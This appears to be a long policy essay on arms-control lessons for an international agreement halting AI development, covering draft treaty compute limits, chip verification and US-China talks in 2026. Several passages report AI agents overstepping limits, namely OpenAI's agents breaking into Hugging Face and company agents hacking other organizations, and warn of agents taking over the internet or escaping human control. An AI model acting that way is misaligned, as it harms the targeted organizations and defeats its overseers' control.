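Aircraft were hard to limit in the 1920s because a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that no one had to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check, but it would have ruined the economy.

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe examined this problem more generally in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Nearly every technology has civilian and military uses, they argue, so dual use alone can't explain why some treaties succeed. They looked instead at how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and at how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need closer access to detect cheating when the two uses look alike. If the technology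 is also widespread, that access takes them into many more places and exposes more military and commercial secrets.

Battleships look unlike anything civilians own, so other countries could monitor them from a distance. Uranium enrichment is harder to monitor because similar machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can concentrate on the few plants that do it. Vaynman and Volpe expect the prospects for arms control to be worst when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely integrated. Verification then requires intrusive inspections across much of the economy, which governments will usually refuse. AI, which Lamberth and Scharre compare to electricity, may fall into this category.

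The biological weapons ban was hard to enforce from the start because many civilian companies use the same equipment as a weapons program. The convention's lack of inspectors was therefore not just an oversight by its drafters. But the technology doesn't explain why the Soviet government chose to expand its program while the United States was closing its own.

### Agreements in uncertain times

The features of a technology also can't explain why two countries sign a treaty in one year and not in another. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) finds that arms control agreements become more likely when a new leader, public unrest or another domestic change makes a country's future policy harder to predict. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

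Uncertainty about a rival can lead countries to sign arms control treaties in two ways. Countries that expect each other to show restraint often don't make a formal agreement, but if one of them becomes less predictable, the others may want a written agreement with some light reporting as a hedge. Countries that expect each other to cheat don't make an agreement either, because it seems pointless. If a rival's politics become unsettled, however, it might comply, and a treaty with strict inspections may be worth the risk.

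Vaynman is describing governments that still doubt each other. A government that was 90 percent sure its rival would cheat may now be 60 percent sure. It still expects cheating, but the odds are good enough to try an agreement that would detect the cheating. In 1987 American officials were arguing about whether Gorbachev's government meant to cooperate, while Soviet officials were studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two governments signed the INF Treaty that December without settling these doubts.

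This finding is awkward for Gray's view, since it means that rivals can reach agreements while they still distrust each other. But it also makes it harder to tell whether a treaty caused weapons cuts, because a new leader may bring about a treaty and also cut weapons for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of money. Vaynman's book is about when governments sign agreements, and she leaves aside whether arms control does any good.

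### When a treaty can be an independent cause

A treaty is most likely to have an effect of its own when a government would keep building if its rival did, but would rather both stopped. Spending and plans from before the negotiations are the best evidence that it would have kept building. The new battleships of 1921 and the missiles of 1987 fit this description better than Nixon's biological weapons, which he gave up without asking for anything in return. Each government must also be able to check, at a risk it can accept, that the other has stopped.

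A treaty needs consequences for cheating as well as a way to detect it. The Soviet Union kept building the Krasnoyarsk radar for years after the United States found it, and agreed to dismantle it only in 1989, when the radar was blocking a treaty Gorbachev wanted. A more demanding treaty needs heavier consequences, and the most credible one is usually that the other side will start building again. That threat works only if the rival can restart its program before the cheater gains a decisive lead.

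A treaty's effect can also weaken over time. Von Stein concluded that a legal promise does little once the conditions behind it change, and the United States and Russia both returned to intermediate-range missiles when they no longer thought the INF Treaty worth keeping. Concern about the consequences can delay withdrawal for years, as it did with the ABM Treaty.

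## What an agreement to end state AI development would prohibit and how it could be checked

A treaty can only end something its parties can identify. Half-built battleships and Pershing II missiles were easy to identify. State AI development is harder to identify because the same work can be public or private, depending on who pays for it and who gives the orders.

State AI development is clearest when a government employs the researchers, owns the computers and decides what to build. It also includes work a company does under state direction, for example if a defense ministry pays for a new model and decides what it should be able to do. A company that builds a model for its own customers and later sells the army access to it is doing ordinary commercial work, even if the army buys a lot. A practical test is whether the government could stop the next model by withdrawing its money or its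 orders.

Orion and Safeguard clearly meet this test because both depended on government money, but most work on the most capable AI systems does not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats an observation by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving the development of AI.

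A treaty that covered only state projects would miss most AI development, and governments could easily get around it. A government could close its own laboratory, wait for a company to build a better model, and then buy the model or take it over. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. An agreement to end state AI development has to cover companies too, and each government would have to bind its own companies through domestic law.

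*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of such an agreement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper points out that Congress has legislated to carry out treaties before. It passed a law in 1998 to make American firms obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If the US government seized companies' chips, the Constitution would require it to pay for them.

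### Training runs in place of nuclear explosions

The test ban kept the Orion spacecraft from flying because it could not move without nuclear explosions. In AI development, the nearest equivalent to this necessary step is the large training run. A developer runs a program on thousands of specialized chips, often for months, that adjusts a model's billions of weights until the model performs well. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, measures the size of the run. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

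AI chips are easier to regulate than most computer equipment because their supply chain depends on a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that TSMC's factories depend on to print chips. China is developing its own supply chain, but a new one would be hard to build in secret.

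A ban on AI training would be harder to check than a ban on nuclear explosions. An explosion is a distinct event that other countries can often detect from far away, whereas a training run is ordinary arithmetic inside a building and can differ from permitted work mainly in scale. Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

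Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a similar one that was legal. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will do harm. A compute limit partly avoids this problem, because chips and electricity are physical things that inspectors can measure.

### What the draft would ban

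The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone, not only states, from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think building such a system with current methods could plausibly lead to human extinction, and they want to halt progress until developers can do it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

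The agreement's main rule would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check the code and allow only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval. Developers could also train existing models further, using at most 10^23 operations per run.

The upper limit is below the amount of computation developers were already using to train models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have, and describes its numbers as best guesses that need more study.

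To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in NVIDIA H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 useful operations a second in training under the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a site open to inspectors, but could still own them and use them remotely. Sixteen chips would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

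| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registering clusters this large | Can satellites help other countries find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

The draft gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, but its schedule allows two years for finding the smallest of these. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips or machines for making them.

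The draft also restricts research. A compute limit alone would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Governments would have to restrict work on more efficient training methods, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

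A council consisting at first of only the United States and China would run the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. The draft allows up to 20 inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country and requires access within 24 hours, but the council must approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block inspections of its own sites. This is a serious weakness in a treaty meant for rivals, although each government would still have its own intelligence agencies, and a refusal would look suspicious.

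Enforcement would start with sanctions and could end with sabotage or air strikes on data centers. The other parties would promise not to treat a limited strike as aggression. Precedents include the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

The withdrawal clause is stricter than any in the Cold War treaties. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, other countries could still attack its data centers if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms are meant to prevent the kind of quick restart that followed the end of the ABM Treaty. But a government determined to leave might also refuse to give up its chips. The proposal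 acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggests stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips.

### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country has described its declared computing accurately and that this computing follows the rules. They must also confirm that the country is doing no undeclared computing, either at known data centers or at hidden ones. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so even an excellent check on declared sites is of little use if hidden sites are easy to run.

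Verification would begin with each country listing its chips and their locations. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list. After that, cameras and guards at the exits would show whether any chips left. This process resembles the INF inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that registries and inspections could be ready in less than a year.

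Inspectors would also need to look for chips missing from the lists. They could compare the lists with manufacturers' sales records, look for buildings with unusual power use, and interview technicians. Large sites are hard to hide because a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and its power lines show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

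Chips could eventually report their locations. A chip would respond to signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Each chip would need a secret digital key that nobody could extract, since otherwise another chip could respond in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to resist a major government with physical access to them.

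### Checking what the chips are doing

A building full of AI chips could be legal under the agreement, because companies also use the chips to run finished models for customers, which is called inference. Inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training, preferably without seeing a company's code or a government's secrets.

One method is meant to prevent large-scale training by limiting the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while small groups of chips can answer customers' text questions almost independently. Engineers could therefore put chips in groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading any code. However, the limits would make the chips harder to use for images and video, and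 better methods of training over slow connections could make the limits ineffective.

Inspectors could also check a company's training records. The company would log each training run, and inspectors would rerun short, randomly chosen segments to see whether the results matched the log. They would need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak the model, and nobody has built one for this purpose.

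A third method would seal each chip and a small monitoring processor in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Researchers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The processor could record what the chip does or block forbidden uses. Both countries would have to be sure that nobody had built a backdoor into the system.

| Method | Time until ready, as estimated by Scher and Thiergart | Main weakness |
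|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and physical counts | Under 1 year | Undeclared chips |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Better methods of training over slow connections |
| Comparing power use with a known pattern | Under 2 years | Inspectors must see the code at least once |
| Locating chips by signal delay | 2–4 years | Theft of the chip's secret key |
| Rerunning parts of declared work | 1–5 years | Needs a computer both sides trust |
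| Sealed monitoring hardware | 2–5 years | Hidden flaws, slow production |

These estimates date from November 2024, but the waiting times may not have shortened much. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on monitoring features built into chips and still expected them to take two to five more years. Until then, governments could make up for the missing technology by letting inspectors live at the data centers and read code, or they could switch the chips off.

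The draft's low limit makes verification harder. A declared data center with 10,000 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, so a forbidden run of 10^24 would use less than 4 percent of its capacity. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the chips' work. Ordinary practice leaves bigger gaps than that, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10^25 operations in theory but takes 1.5 × 10^25, a difference of five times the draft's limit.

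Slow connections don't fully solve this either. A group of 128 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations by itself in about three months, so the draft would need to require smaller groups or additional checks. Baker and colleagues limit their study to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. On H100s that means at least 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's limit. The technical reports therefore make a better case for verifying a higher limit than for verifying the draft's.

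### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Three of the six kinds of checking that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people and need little new technology: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The other three use features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but they expect that governments could defeat the technical checks until engineers develop and test them much further.

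The draft agreement offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families and cancels any employment contract that would silence them. These protections rest on the hope that people working on a secret project would be afraid of what they were building. The proposal also treats the number of people to watch as manageable, with about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies and perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work.

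The Soviet biological weapons program is a reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers. It had tens of thousands of staff but stayed secret for 17 years after 1972, and an AI project could be much smaller. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### Better algorithms

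The most basic difficulty is that a fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive every year. Both the draft and the earlier report by Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^25 operations to train when the agreement begins, ten times the limit, an equally capable model could be trained within the limit a little over two years later.

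| Years after the start | Compute needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 20 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3 months |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 10 days |

After a little more than two years, the compute needed to train the model would fall below the limit for banned runs. After about six years and four months, anyone could train it without permission on unmonitored chips. Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. AI systems that help with research could speed up progress further.

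The ban on research is meant to prevent this. If it slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same model would take 17 years to reach the unmonitored range. But the ban is the hardest part of the draft to check. Scher and colleagues concede that an effort to find a new approach to AI might involve only a few people with ordinary computers. The agreement's technical body could respond by lowering the compute limits, but this would eventually mean monitoring home computers, which they oppose.

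Baker and colleagues conclude that it is probably not viable to hold AI below a fixed level of compute or ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and prepare defenses before similar systems spread. On this view, an agreement could delay dangerous AI for some years but not end its development permanently.

### Models that already exist

Destroying a missile under the INF Treaty reduced one side's arsenal by one, but deleting a model does not eliminate it if someone has kept a copy, and inspectors can't prove that nobody has. Developers have also published the weights of many models. The draft treats these weights as impossible for any government to recall and limits only how much further training the models can get.

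Scher and colleagues' draft agreement leaves inference mostly unrestricted because, in August 2025, they thought that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That judgment is out of date. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so running them could help produce the better algorithms that the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues wrote that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures.

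Checking how people use a model is harder than checking for large training runs, because a few chips may be enough to run a model and an inspector would have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart think the best hope is to keep a model's weights locked inside a few data centers from the day someone trains it. Security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing them could take many years to develop, and it would come too late for models whose weights have already leaked or been published.

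The chips would also remain, and a country that expelled the inspectors could use them at once. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. North Korea needed longer than that to restart its small reactor. Scher and colleagues considered requiring countries to scrap their chips and chip factories, so that a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think good monitoring and a real threat of force would be enough.

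### Small hidden sites

A government might leave some chips off its list from the start. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts. Such a site might not stand out, because around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts and most data center computing has nothing to do with AI. It could complete a run of 10^24 operations in a little over two days. For a larger run, a government could link 20 of these sites, and a major power could easily afford that even if it cost 30 percent more than using a single site.

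The initial count of chips would also be uncertain. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 1,000 of these, if kept hidden, could exceed the draft's limit in 12 days. The United States has far more legally purchased chips, and China would have its own reasons to doubt the American list.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for the buildings that house them. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors, so inspectors could follow almost every new chip. Chips hidden before tracking began would gradually become less of a problem, because AI chips usually last only a few years. The first years would be the most dangerous, unless algorithms improved so fast that the shrinking hidden stock could still train better models.

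### Civilian and secret uses of the same chips

Hospitals, banks, software companies and armies all use AI chips, which puts the chips in the category that Vaynman and Volpe consider worst for arms control. The draft therefore allows civilian use under supervision. This also gives countries a reason to join, since outsiders would get no chips.

Military and intelligence data centers are the difficult case. The draft lets the technical body use less intrusive methods there, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. The draft acknowledges that other countries may think this unfair. Inspection would also be lightest where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

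Computers can check some facts about an AI model without showing an inspector the underlying data. A feature called Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed test on a model and see only whether it passed. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic, but they expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. A secure version would let inspectors check more while learning fewer secrets, which would weaken the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control.

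Monitoring on this scale could also help a government control its own people. Under the draft, officials would track researchers' jobs and forbid researchers to teach or publish certain ideas. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the alternative is worse, because a group of ten or fewer people might control a superintelligence. Their argument assumes that superintelligence is near and that someone could control it, so a reader who doubts either point has less reason to accept the surveillance.

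### When the limits would be lifted

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how such an agreement should end. None of the eight cases he studied, including the ABM Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, defined the conditions under which the treaty would have achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set time limits or rules for leaving early.

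Finke compared seven ways of deciding when to relax a compute limit. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it may arrive when AI is still dangerous, and companies could spend the waiting time preparing to race. Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide to whether the danger has passed, but governments would struggle to agree on how to measure it. A period without serious AI accidents would be easy to check, but it would provide little evidence about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

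Finke's recommendation combines several of these. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for lifting the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave early with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data center. He chose this period so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

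The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a record of solving safety problems over several years and broadly agree that their methods work. The United States and China would both have to consent to any change, so either could keep the limits in place as long as both remained members. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted the limits to end could refuse to extend them and wait for them to expire.

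Finke also assumes that AI would keep improving under the compute limit, because the limit would not stop algorithms and data from getting better. If better algorithms made each operation three times as useful every year, then after five years 10^24 operations would be as useful as 2.4 × 10^26 had been at the start. A five-year limit could give governments time to prepare, but it would only delay state AI development.

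## Whether the United States and China would accept such an agreement

Even a five-year limit on training would need the consent of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. As of December 2026, they have not agreed to any limits on what AI either may build.

### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the White House in late September, they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

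On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

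The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for more coordination on AI's security risks, and Trump listed super intelligence alongside farm products and energy as an area for cooperation, according to the Chinese state news agency's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026). Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). The next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint guardrails for AI, but he did not specify any, according to the Russian news agency's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (RIA Novosti, 2026).

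Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This position extends a 2024 understanding that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how human involvement would work.

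Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argued before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue and the alert channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other, so that an accident or a misread signal is less likely to start a conflict. The dialogue and the channel do not limit either country's AI work, change the balance of AI power, or include verification or enforcement. The Shenzhen statements fit the same description.

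### The companies ask to slow down

AI companies have called for limits more than either government has. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

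That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development. A few days before Amodei's statement, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

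The company leaders asked to slow development, which they called "pacing", not to end it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, summarizes Amodei's plan as action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. She grants that people may fairly wonder whether companies leading a race want it slowed to protect their own position, but she thinks recent events make that harder to believe. The companies' conduct suggests they want restraint mainly if others share it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models in July after their agents hacked other organizations, but largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

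On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking into systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Mahmood points out that nothing in it legally compels the companies to act (*The AI accord leaves weapons out*, 2026).

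The United States and China would both accept a binding halt to AI development only if each feared continuing more than stopping, was willing to keep its position relative to the other, expected to detect cheating in time, and could make its own companies and agencies comply.

### Which danger each government fears more

Neither government behaves as if continuing AI development were more dangerous than stopping. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Lonergan quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and in its latest five-year plan China's government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

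Bessent's reason leaves some room for an agreement, because he did not say that a pause would hurt the United States if China joined it. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese cooperation might therefore change the American position, though it admits that it might not. President Harding was similarly ready to race before the naval conference of 1921 if the other powers refused limits. But his government also proposed a list of ships to scrap, whereas the Trump administration has proposed no limit on AI that China could accept or reject.

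China's leaders have their own reason to worry, because an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's rule. China's spy chief has warned of such a threat, according to Mahmood. The Center for American Progress thinks the party probably trusts its control over Chinese companies and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. That would give Beijing a motive to slow American development, but not necessarily its own.

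The two governments could address much of what they fear from AI without halting its development. Both want to prevent terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons and to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war. They could restrict access to dangerous models and keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

Experts also disagree about whether stopping would be safer. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety, which could cause catastrophic accidents or war. Sarah Kreps thinks a long, uncertain approach to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) may be the most dangerous period, because governments could misjudge how close their rivals are. A faster and more open race might shorten that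 period. If she is right, a halt could prolong the danger unless inspections were good enough to remove the uncertainty.

A serious accident could change both governments' minds. McGuire notes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and the Partial Test Ban Treaty only nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that Chinese leaders have never faced a comparable crisis with Washington. But those agreements did not stop either country from building nuclear weapons, and an AI crisis might likewise produce only a hotline and a narrow ban. So far, the Hugging Face break-in has been followed by an alert channel, which is roughly a hotline.

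American voters are more open to slowing AI development than their government is. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 55 percent said slowing it would be good. But the reported question did not mention China, and voters who favor a slowdown may not want one that binds only American companies.

### Accepting second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to "throttle" Chinese AI, or hold back its progress, and give up that threat in exchange for limits on both countries. Throttling would then be a bargaining chip, as Safeguard was in the missile talks. They had already argued that international collaboration made more sense than a race in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (March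 2025), after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones.

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council, also wants more pressure, but wants the eventual deal to preserve the American lead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he puts that lead at six months to a year. He thinks a deal is extremely unlikely while China believes it can catch up. In his earlier article, he estimates that much tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, partly because China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. China might then accept limits before its position got worse.

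One problem with this plan is that export controls meant to widen the American lead would support Beijing's suspicion that safety talks are another way to hold China back. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster asked the United States in a post to distinguish real security threats from "what is merely technological competition", and such controls are competition. According to *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations the day after the Shenzhen meeting.

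A longer lead could also make the United States less willing to stop. In a simple example with invented numbers, each government values finishing ahead at 100, finishing behind at 40, and a disaster that ruins both countries at 0. A halt now is worth 80 to the United States, which would keep a small lead, and 50 to China. If p is the risk of disaster and q is a country's chance of finishing ahead, then racing is worth

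(1 − p) × [100q + 40(1 − q)].

A government prefers the halt when racing has a lower expected value. For example, if the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning the race, racing without a disaster is worth 82 to it. Even a 3 percent risk of disaster lowers that below 80, the value of the halt.

| Chance that the United States finishes ahead | Risk of disaster above which the United States prefers a halt | Risk of disaster above which China prefers a halt |
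|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | 29% |
| 70% | 2% | 14% |
| 90% | 15% | Any |

If the American chance of winning rises from 70 to 90 percent, China is willing to stop at any level of risk. But the United States wants to continue unless the risk is above 15 percent, so the two governments are no closer to a deal. A deal is harder to reach if both are optimistic. If the United States puts its chance of winning at 90 percent while China thinks the race is even, both will stop only if they put the risk above 29 percent.

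Freezing a two-year lead would be worth more than 80 to the United States, as McGuire could point out, but it would also be worth less than 50 to China.

Another essay in Lawfare questions whether a lead is worth much. Because digital technology spreads quickly, the essay's author expects a continuing competition with no finish line and only minimal rewards for being temporarily ahead. If both governments believed this, they would have less reason to race. But a halt could make a temporary lead last by stopping the country behind from catching up. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would reduce this problem by setting the same low training limit for everyone, below what the leading companies in both countries already use. But the United States would still have better existing models and more chips to run them on.

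### Agreements between unequals

McGuire's strategy depends on the claim, made in the Council on Foreign Relations article, that rivals have agreed to limit strategically critical technology only when they were already equal overall or when one of them had concluded that it could not win. His examples include SALT II, START and New START, which set identical limits on long-range nuclear forces. The INF Treaty is his main exception to equality, because the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He attributes this to Gorbachev's belief that his country could no longer afford the race. Mahmood makes the argument more simply, writing that past treaties worked because they regulated power between equals.

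A country may accept an arms treaty that allows its rivals more weapons. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain, and all three navies scrapped ships.

McGuire's fuller version can explain Japan's choice. Japan could not afford to keep building at the same pace, so Admiral Katō may have decided that a fixed ratio was better than losing further ground. The United States is harder to explain, because it was the country best able to win a building race, yet it settled for equality with Britain. McGuire could answer that the United States had not yet gained the lead and that Congress was reluctant to pay for it. But then a country with the resources to win may still prefer not to try, and his advice to pressure China makes little allowance for that.

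The fuller version is also hard to test, because whenever a weaker country signs, a historian can say that it must have concluded it could not win. To avoid this circularity, McGuire would need evidence from before the negotiations that its leaders had given up. Some exists for Gorbachev and Katō, but Katō was also bargaining. He accepted the lower ratio in return for limits on foreign bases, so he may have thought that the smaller fleet would be strong enough where it mattered. China might similarly accept less computing power in return for something it valued more, such as access to chips for civilian use.

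An unequal agreement may not last. Japan accepted a lower limit on its navy while that seemed better than an arms race, but its government changed its mind and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors limited government, argues that the other navies were then left organized around limits that Japan no longer accepted. This is partly right, since years of building to the limits had shaped their fleets. But the treaty ended for every member two years after one gave notice, so it did not bind the others while Japan built freely. A Chinese government that signed under pressure might leave, as Japan did, once it could make enough chips of its own.

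### Catching a cheat in time

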